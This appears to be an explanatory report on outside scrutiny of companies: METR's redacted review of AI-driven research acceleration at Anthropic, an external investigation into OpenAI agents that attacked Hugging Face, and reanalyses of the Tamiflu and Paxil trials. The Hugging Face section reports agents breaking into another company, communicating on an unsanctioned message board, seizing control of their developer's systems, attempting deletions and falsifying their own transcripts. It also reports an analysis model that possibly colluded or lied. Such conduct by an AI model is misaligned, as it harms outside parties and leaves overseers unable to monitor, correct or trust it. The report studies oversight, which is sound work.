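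METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the causes add together, a company working at twice its old pace would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

Access to the internal models affected the estimate. The unreleased models' scores make it hard to argue that the abilities of Anthropic's models jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument.

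### The evidence that readers can't see

METR had better evidence than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of it. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, that would prevent research from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is a serious gap because forecasts of what happens next depend heavily on whether a bottleneck exists.

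Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but the full report still might not convince a sceptic. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it.

In one case METR's access allowed it to check a public report against the private version. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that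 one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its best guess, but it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.3, and the public had no way to tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

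METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had passed the acceleration threshold. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

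### Redaction and the alternatives

METR's terms with Anthropic have varied from one project to the next, as has the use Anthropic made of its rights:

| METR's work | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the 2025 sabotage report | Review before publication | Made no changes |
| Review of the misalignment section of the August 2026 report | Veto publication or redact any part | Made no redactions, but its feedback led to minor changes |
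| November 2026 assessment of research speed | Redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted the most under terms that gave it no veto, probably because METR had learned far more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight, whereas the November team had eleven weeks of access to internal data. A statement that a company redacted nothing therefore doesn't by itself show openness, because the evaluator may have seen little worth redacting.

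Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In October it had said more generally that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its solution was to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The explanation is plausible, because an account of exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace could help competitors do the same, which would worry anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders who can't read the redacted passages can't tell how much each motive mattered.

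METR accepts that companies will redact some information, but wants to be free to say when they have done so and whether its findings depend on what is missing, as it was in November. After the pilot with four companies, it also called for regular outside assessments throughout the industry and for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. With such standards, redactions would depend less on what an evaluator is willing to dispute.

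In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that more of the evidence should be public because the science of losing control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify companies' claims. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. A financial auditor's signature is useful partly because accountants largely agree on how to count money. Until AI evaluators have similar agreement, readers who can't see the evidence depend on the judgment of a few people, and other researchers can't correct those people's mistakes.

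Full publication would give competitors the information Anthropic wants to keep from them, so some proposals involve showing the evidence to only a few more people. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and would like Congress to see the unredacted report. A less drastic option is to let a second evaluator study the same material and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, so it would help readers to know whether a second team interpreted it the same way.

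## The Hugging Face attack: investigating an incident on the developer's premises

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until about a week later.

METR's company-wide review had mostly concerned what internal agents might do. Investigating the Hugging Face attack meant establishing what agents had done, and much of the evidence, including the agents' reasoning, was on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI invited three outsiders to examine it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access and its limits in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

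### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and the full archive of a message board that the agents had used without permission. The archive arrived late on the last day. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice.

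| Visit | Transcripts available | How much they later proved to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Not measured at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Well over 95% of activity on the message board |

The later transcripts were also a fairer selection. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the break-in, which missed agents whose involvement didn't match those signs. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the message board in the week of the attack.

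The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

OpenAI had agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the scope and terms of their work, which probably gave the investigators some leverage. After the first visit, they asked for a much broader set of data but said they would continue without it if the report clearly described what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer. When the investigators warned in their next draft that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the attack, OpenAI checked the figure itself and provided most of the missing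 transcripts.

### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support this. The investigators couldn't check OpenAI's reason for the start date, and almost everything they read was from 7 July or later.

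The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded several questions that METR had wanted such investigations to answer, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

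About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which the investigators could not prompt. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it limited the investigation. The investigators could read the reasons the model had written down but could not test them, for example by repeating the exercise with different instructions.

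They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could ask for a dataset, and OpenAI would decide whether to provide it.

### Tracing a hundred messages

An investigator who relies on documents chosen by the company needs a way to detect what the company left out. Here the message board provided one. A message posted by an agent should appear both in the board's archive and in that agent's transcript, so a message found only in the archive suggests that a transcript is missing.

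On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to their authors. By itself, three out of 15 is consistent with anywhere from about 4% to 48% of the attack messages being traceable. The search also missed some, since OpenAI later traced six of the same 15. OpenAI then repeated the check with around 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the true share was roughly 30%.

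On the third visit, the investigators repeated the check with the larger set of transcripts:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
2. For each message, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written it. If it failed, it tried again by other methods.
3. The investigators sorted the results by how good the match was.

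The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent that had probably written the message, or written a program that sent it, but not the action itself. In some of these cases the transcript stopped before the message appeared. One message had no identifiable author. (The categories in the published breakdown add up to 101, so one of the counts must be slightly off.)

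From this Wijk and colleagues inferred that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. To see how firmly the sample supports that, suppose that a share m of all messages came from agents whose transcripts were missing. The chance of drawing no more than one such message in 100 is

(1 − m)^100 + 100m(1 − m)^99

This falls to 5% when m is about 4.7%, so the sample is good evidence that coverage was at least 95%. The best estimate is 99%, which fits "well over 95%", but a sample of this size can't guarantee that coverage was that high. The estimate would drop to 93% if all six probable matches were wrong.

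Most of the agents' transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent did, and some ended early. Allowing for those gaps, the investigators thought they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The check also offers some protection against deliberate withholding. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to hide an agent, but to do so it would have had to remove both the agent's transcript and its messages, and replies from other agents might still have mentioned it.

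However, the sample provides little evidence about rare events. The archive contained about 63,000 messages, excluding files, so 1% is about 630 messages, and an important decision could take up only a few. Agents that posted often are also far more likely to appear in the sample than agents that posted once, and agents that only read the board can't appear at all.

The sample also can't include anything that never reached the archive. The agents communicated in other places too. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication on the storage system they were using, which the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully. By the time OpenAI copied the archive on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to make deleting messages relatively feasible. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed.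 They couldn't rule out a successful deletion, because they had no transcripts from the last few days before the copy.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

When Cruise employees told regulators about the company's accident, they left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the video still showed it. The Hugging Face investigators had to work from a record that some of the agents had tampered with. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the log did not match what the agent had done.

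All the cases the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, though a perfect falsification would leave no trace in the transcript. Their search also missed at least one case they knew about from elsewhere, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

Wijk and colleagues doubt that this happened on a large scale. They saw crude tests, but none of the intermediate attempts they would have expected if agents had progressed to falsification that left no trace. They also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, although they didn't search for them thoroughly. Their argument is reasonable for the week they studied, but weaker for the days afterwards, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems.

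Raw chains of thought helped the investigation a great deal because agents often wrote openly about wanting to change their records. A search found no attempts to disguise that reasoning. An investigator with only a list of each agent's actions would have had much less reason to suspect that some entries were false.

### An AI analyst that had been involved

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take a person about 50 hours to read. The investigators had three people on site for six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and checked selected passages by hand. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) called the need to use AI to investigate AI a paradox.

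Some of the errors were ordinary. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators didn't notice either mistake for some time. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for the investigators to verify in full.

Bias is harder to correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, its review suggested that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

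The third possibility is that GPT-5.6 Sol lied. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. It had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators worried that reading about this might make it more likely to do so again.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of agents on the message board is fairly easy to verify from the records, but descriptions of what the agents were trying to do and how well they coordinated depend much more on which passages the analyst selected. The tracing check also used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the estimate of how complete the evidence was depends partly on the same model.

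Without AI, the investigators could not have done similar work in the time they had, but a model from another developer could have repeated part of it. OpenAI would probably not want to send raw chains of thought to a competitor's servers, so it could run an open-weight model on its own computers instead. That model might be worse at the analysis, but it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases.

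### The dispute over the investigation's independence

Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI voluntarily brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let busy staff answer their questions. Critics, including the chief executive of Redwood Research, Greenblatt's organisation, say the investigation missed the most important part.

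One objection is that the investigation covered too narrow a range of dates. The investigators could not study the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had gone on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. For anyone worried about losing control of AI, agents that gain control of their developer's systems are arguably more alarming than agents that break into another company, because the developer relies on those systems to monitor and stop the agents.

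OpenAI's own 37-page account covers the longer period, from before the attack to the days that followed, while the outside team's 91 pages concentrate on a single week. Forlini (2026) compared the two reports, which came out on the same day, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, external advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings. But the METR and Redwood team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their remit, so their report isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's version of events.

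Critics also object to OpenAI's power over the report's text. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations from raw chains of thought. The investigators' private version had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

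The investigators knew that a report too uncomfortable for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this influenced their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Some critics think no other industry would call such an arrangement independent.

Both verdicts can be right. As a first look at one week, the investigation gave the public far more to go on than OpenAI's word, but it fell well short of the full inquiry METR had described the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outsiders to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. It thought this might take weeks or months, but that a narrower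 first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

Other companies have begun to follow the precedent. Claude models had also broken into outside systems during tests, and Anthropic had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The outside investigation helped before METR had read anything, because Anthropic found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share, in a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

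In November OpenAI signed agreements for four outside assessors, including METR, to work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that it fell short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### What an air-accident investigator can demand

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate without an invitation from the airline. The *Inspections and autopsies* section of the U.S. Code lets NTSB staff enter the site, do anything necessary to investigate, and inspect any related record or facility. Only the NTSB decides how to test the wreckage, who carries out the tests and who may watch. Since 2024, the law has also explicitly allowed the NTSB to require manufacturers to hand over recorders, the information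 needed to read them, and design data for its own simulations.

| | Air-accident investigators | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A legal right | By invitation, three times |
| Records | Any related to the investigation | Those OpenAI agreed to provide |
| Tests | The NTSB decides | No tests on the main model |
| Design information | The NTSB can require it | Training was outside the scope |

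With similar powers, the investigators could have followed the agents' activity past 13 July and looked for its origins in training. They would also have had less reason to worry that an awkward report would discourage other companies from admitting investigators, since those companies couldn't have refused. Legal powers wouldn't have solved the problem of falsified transcripts, or given three people enough time to read all the transcripts.

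Some American authorities can already force an AI company to produce evidence. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) used the state's consumer protection law to order OpenAI to hand over documents about the incident. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena contained 16 requests, including one for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about a model test. Alabama has a power to compel evidence that METR and Redwood lacked, but its lawyers would need technical help to understand 1,300 transcripts.

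## Tamiflu and Paxil: drug trials re-examined from company records

Outsiders can't buy Figure's robots or an unreleased AI model, but anyone with a prescription can buy a medicine, and a laboratory can confirm that the tablets contain what is listed on the label. Finding out whether the medicine works takes a trial, in which researchers give it to hundreds of patients, give a placebo (a dummy pill) to hundreds of others, and compare the two groups. The manufacturer usually pays for these trials and keeps the records.

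Independent researchers spent years trying to see company records of trials of the flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir), made by Roche, and the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine), made by the company now called GSK. In both cases, the conclusions they drew from the records were less favourable than those in the journal articles doctors had been reading.

### Four layers of trial evidence

During a trial, doctors record each patient's symptoms, test results and side effects on case report forms. The company enters these in a database, translates the doctors' descriptions of side effects into standard terms, and analyses the data. It then writes a clinical study report, the full technical report for regulators. The journal article summarises all this, often in about ten pages. A public registry also lists the trial and, later, its main results.

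| Layer | What it contains | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Main results and the authors' interpretation | Anyone, sometimes for a fee |
| Registry entry | Design, planned measures and, later, summary results | Anyone |
| Clinical study report | Protocol (the trial's plan), methods, full tables and accounts of serious side effects | Regulators, and the public for some drugs |
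| Individual patient records | Case report forms and data on each patient | The company, the trial's doctors, regulators, and approved researchers for some trials |

Regulators can examine drug trials in the most detail. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally receives data on individual patients when a company applies for approval, and its statisticians can rerun the company's analyses. Its inspectors may also read and copy trial records at the company and the clinics, and compare a patient's medical notes with what the company reported, but they visit only some of the clinics. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has relied more on clinical study reports, although it can ask for patient data and request inspections.

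These powers let regulators check claims about the company's conduct that a reader of the article has to take on trust. But a regulator's main job is to decide whether a company may sell a drug and what the company may claim on the label. If a journal article is more favorable than the regulator's own review, the agency doesn't have to correct it.

### The claim that Tamiflu prevents complications

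Governments stockpiled Tamiflu for a flu pandemic largely because they hoped it would prevent pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. Britain alone had spent £424 million on it by 2013. Much of the support for this came from a 2003 article by Kaiser and colleagues, most of whom worked for Roche. They pooled ten of the company's trials. Among patients with confirmed flu, 4.6% of those who took Tamiflu developed a chest complication that led to antibiotics, compared with 10.3% of those on placebo. The share admitted to hospital was 0.7% with Tamiflu and 1.7% with placebo.

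Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this article in its own review of flu drugs. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in medical journals. The Cochrane reviewers asked the article's authors for the data on the other eight, and were referred to Roche. Roche offered access if the reviewers signed a confidentiality agreement, which would also have barred them from disclosing its terms. They declined, and Roche sent excerpts that were too short for them to check the analysis.

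The reviewers therefore left out the eight trials. In December 2009 they reported that the remaining evidence was not enough to show that Tamiflu reduced complications. This did not refute the claim, since the unpublished trials might have supported it.

The FDA had seen far more of the evidence, and Tamiflu's American label stated that nobody had shown the drug to prevent serious bacterial complications of flu. A careful reader could therefore have known that the regulator was unconvinced, but the label didn't explain why, and the journal article gave doctors the opposite impression.

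### Getting the full reports

Roche promised in December 2009 to provide full study reports, but it first sent only the opening part of each report for the ten trials. The reviewers had more success with the EMA. It began releasing documents much more freely after the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU bodies, sided in 2010 with researchers who wanted reports on two obesity drugs. The BMJ, a British medical journal, published the reviewers' correspondence with Roche and campaigned for the data. Roche supplied the full reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

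*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) is a review based on clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. It included 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants.

In the trials, adults on Tamiflu began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner on average, after 6.3 days instead of 7. Healthy children began to feel better about 29 hours sooner. Compared with placebo, Tamiflu caused nausea in about one more adult in every 28 and vomiting in about one more in every 22. When people took it to avoid catching flu, it prevented symptomatic flu in about one person in 33 but caused psychiatric side effects in about one in 94.

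The effect on hospital admissions in adults was not statistically significant. This is only limited evidence against Tamiflu, because the 95% confidence interval extended nearly a percentage point in either direction. If 1.7% of untreated patients go to hospital, the data were compatible with Tamiflu preventing almost half of those admissions or increasing them by a similar amount.

The full reports also showed that most of the trials had no strict definition of pneumonia and didn't require an X-ray to diagnose it. Doctors in the trials reported pneumonia about one percentage point less often in adults on Tamiflu, but the reduction wasn't significant in the trials with a more detailed diagnostic form. Someone with only the journal articles could not easily have discovered how loosely the trials defined this complication.

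### Roche's reply and a rival analysis

Roche rejected the review's conclusions. It criticised the reviewers' methods, including their decision to exclude observational studies, in which researchers compare patients who happened to receive a drug with patients who did not.

In 2015 Dobson and colleagues published a rival analysis in *The Lancet*, with funding from Roche. They had data on 4,328 individual patients from nine trials, whereas the Cochrane team had worked from reports. Among patients with confirmed flu, they found that Tamiflu reduced chest complications treated with antibiotics from 8.7% to 4.9% and hospital admissions from 1.7% to 0.6%. They also found more nausea and vomiting with Tamiflu, at rates close to those Cochrane had found.

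The seemingly contradictory results on hospital admissions may be compatible. About two-thirds of the patients in Roche's treatment trials had confirmed flu, and the rest had similar symptoms from other causes. If Tamiflu prevented 1.1 admissions per 100 flu patients and none among the others, it would prevent about 0.7 per 100 patients overall, which is just inside Cochrane's confidence interval.

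The larger disagreement is about whether to count everyone who entered the trials or only the patients confirmed to have flu. The trials confirmed many cases partly by a later rise in antibodies, and the Cochrane reviewers suspected that Tamiflu itself weakens the antibody response. If it does, some treated patients with flu would have been left out of the confirmed group, and the remaining treated and untreated patients would no longer be comparable. Counting everyone avoids this bias but dilutes any benefit, because some of them did not have flu.

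*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that both sides accept that Tamiflu shortens symptoms in otherwise healthy people by up to a day, but disagree about why. Investigators sponsored by Roche think the effect is specific to the flu virus, and the Cochrane group thinks it is not. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials with 6,295 infected outpatients and found no significant reduction in hospital admissions. They counted only infected patients, as Dobson and colleagues had done, so the claim that Tamiflu reduces admissions now looks weaker even under the method that favours the drug.

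### Study 329

The dispute over Paxil concerns one trial. Between 1994 and 1997, SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 with major depression at 12 psychiatric centres in the United States and Canada. The company randomly assigned them to eight weeks of paroxetine (Paxil), imipramine (an older antidepressant) or placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors were supposed to know which treatment each patient received.

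The protocol named two main measures of success. One was the average fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton depression scale, which runs from 0 to 52. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The company had specified that a four-point difference between drug and placebo would be large enough to matter to patients.

In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 co-authors reported the results in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. They concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective for adolescents with major depression.

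The Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials initiative later identified Study 329 as misreported. It asks companies to publish or correct such trials, and encourages outsiders to do so if the companies won't. GSK declined to correct the article, saying it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views" of its authors. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) published their own analysis, *Restoring Study 329*, in the BMJ.

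| Result | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour: 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same: 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

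Paroxetine beat placebo by only 1.6 points. If neither drug worked, chance would produce differences this large or larger between the three groups about one time in five. The differences in response rates weren't significant either.

### How a failed trial became a success

These efficacy results agreed with the company's clinical study report. Le Noury and colleagues reached a different conclusion from the 2001 article because they used only the measures named in the protocol. The article also reported four measures that the protocol didn't mention, and paroxetine did significantly better only on those.

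Adding measures makes a false success more likely. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that a useless drug appears to work on at least one of n independent measures is

1 − 0.95^n

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% for a single measure. The clinical study report compared the drugs with placebo on 28 measures, which would raise the chance to 76% if the measures were independent. The true figure would be lower because many of the measures overlap, so a patient who does well on one tends to do well on others. Still, a few significant results among so many comparisons are weak evidence that a drug works. The 2001 article did not correct for the number of comparisons.

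According to the clinical study report, the company chose the extra measures in an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If so, the company could not have known that paroxetine did well on those measures when it chose them. The reanalysis team repeatedly asked GSK for the plan but never received it. The team had every patient's data and could recalculate any result, but without a dated document it could not check when the company had chosen the measures.

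### Reading patient records through a "periscope"

The clinical study report was not enough to assess side effects. Some events described in its accounts of individual patients were missing from its lists of side effects, so the reanalysis team asked GSK for the original case report forms.

After long negotiations, GSK provided the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages with identifying details removed. The researchers could read them only through a remote desktop, which they called the "periscope". It showed one page at a time and didn't allow printing. They couldn't write notes in the margins, sort the forms, or prepare packets for several people to assess independently. In practice, one person read the forms and a colleague helped with unclear cases.

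The researchers read the forms of 93 patients, or 34%, in about a thousand hours. At that pace, reading the whole set would have taken one person about a year and a half of full-time work. They chose the 85 patients whom the company listed as leaving the trial in the first eight weeks and eight others who had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing without explanation, sometimes more than 100 from one patient's form.

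The company's lists left out 23 of the 159 side effects recorded on the forms of the 31 paroxetine patients in this group. They also left out 17 of 257 side effects on imipramine and 10 of 77 on placebo. These rates might not apply to the other patients, because people who leave a trial early are more likely to have had complicated side effects.

The arrangement helped protect patients' privacy and gave outsiders far more access than most companies offered at the time. But it let GSK say truthfully that it had made all the records available, when outsiders could realistically read only a third of them.

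### Counting suicidal behaviour

The team raised the count of suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine from five to 11 by reclassifying events that were already in the clinical study report, so the increase didn't depend on the periscope. The company had coded many of these events as "emotional lability", which most readers would take to mean moodiness. The team instead used terms from a standard medical dictionary, such as "suicidal ideation" and "self harm/attempted suicide". It also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug at the end of the eight weeks.

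By a standard exact test, a drug with no effect would produce a split as uneven as five against one about 21% of the time in groups of this size, and one as uneven as 11 against two about 2% of the time. Le Noury and colleagues deliberately ran no such tests on side effects, because they thought nobody could validly interpret the results in a trial designed to measure something else. They objected that the original authors and GSK had dismissed the harms partly because the differences weren't statistically significant.

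Reclassifying cases also takes judgment, and the team named three patients whose cases other researchers might reasonably classify differently. The team coded the cases without knowing which drug each patient had taken, which reduces the risk that they favoured their own theory. Two team members had worked for people suing drug companies, according to the BMJ's page for the reanalysis. The team published its data tables and working notes so that anyone who distrusts them can recount the cases.

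Ten of the original authors replied in the BMJ that their trial had not been misreported. They said they had chosen the extra measures before they knew who had taken which drug, and that critics should judge a trial designed in the early 1990s by the standards of that time. This defence is somewhat persuasive for the unfamiliar terms used to classify side effects, but less so for the main measures, because the company's own protocol had already named those.

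### Lawsuits and the journal's response

Courts and prosecutors have done more about Study 329 than the journal that published it. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004. GSK settled and agreed to post trial results online, and its website later hosted the clinical study report that the reanalysis team used.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges over several drugs. The charges included unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it, and the allegation that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial.

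The journal took no formal action until 30 September 2025, when it attached an expression of concern (a notice that warns readers of possible problems) to the article. According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), the lawyer George Murgatroyd had sued the journal's owner and publisher three weeks earlier to force a retraction. The notice doesn't specify the concerns. The journal's owner called it an interim measure during a review.

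A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article was a consumer product under the law he relied on. He can refile with a different legal argument. In April, Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that he was still waiting for the result of the journal's review. The article was still available and unretracted almost 25 years after publication.

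### How often journals and the FDA disagree

Tamiflu and Study 329 became famous because something had gone wrong, so we can't tell from them how common such problems are. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from FDA reviews and systematically looked for matching journal articles. Companies must tell the FDA about their trials before starting them, and must report the results if they want approval, so the FDA's files are a nearly complete list of trials.

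*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for four newer drugs and compared them with the older ones. A trial counted as positive if the FDA had judged that the drug clearly beat placebo on the main measure.

| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
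| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials that journals reported as negative | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Of the older drugs' 37 negative trials, 22 never appeared in a journal and another 11 appeared as if they had been positive. To a doctor who read all 51 published trials, more than nine in ten would have appeared positive, but only half of the trials in the FDA's files were.

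The effect size is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' scores vary. If the standard deviation is eight points on the Hamilton scale, an effect size of 0.41 is a difference of about 3.3 points, and 0.31 is about 2.5. The journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third, but in the FDA data the drugs still worked better than placebo on average.

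Reporting had improved for the newer drugs, though unevenly. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, journals reported every trial in line with the FDA's verdict. All five negative vilazodone trials were never published. One article covered two negative desvenlafaxine trials and emphasised a positive combined result, which depended on a different statistical treatment of patients who had dropped out.

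The remaining exaggeration of the newer drugs' benefits is also less certain. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both the journals and the FDA's files. Their comparison did not cover side effects or drugs approved after 2013.

The antidepressant Auvelity may be a more recent case. Kennedy (2026), in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, argues that a trial of the drug failed according to the FDA's analysis but appeared as a clear success in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Kennedy, a doctor, spent more than 200 hours on FDA documents, trial documents and legal filings.

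### What outsiders can obtain now

The US FDA publishes its scientific reviews of most newly approved drugs, which made Turner's comparisons possible. It doesn't routinely publish the companies' clinical study reports. Researchers can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but they may wait a long time and receive heavily redacted pages.

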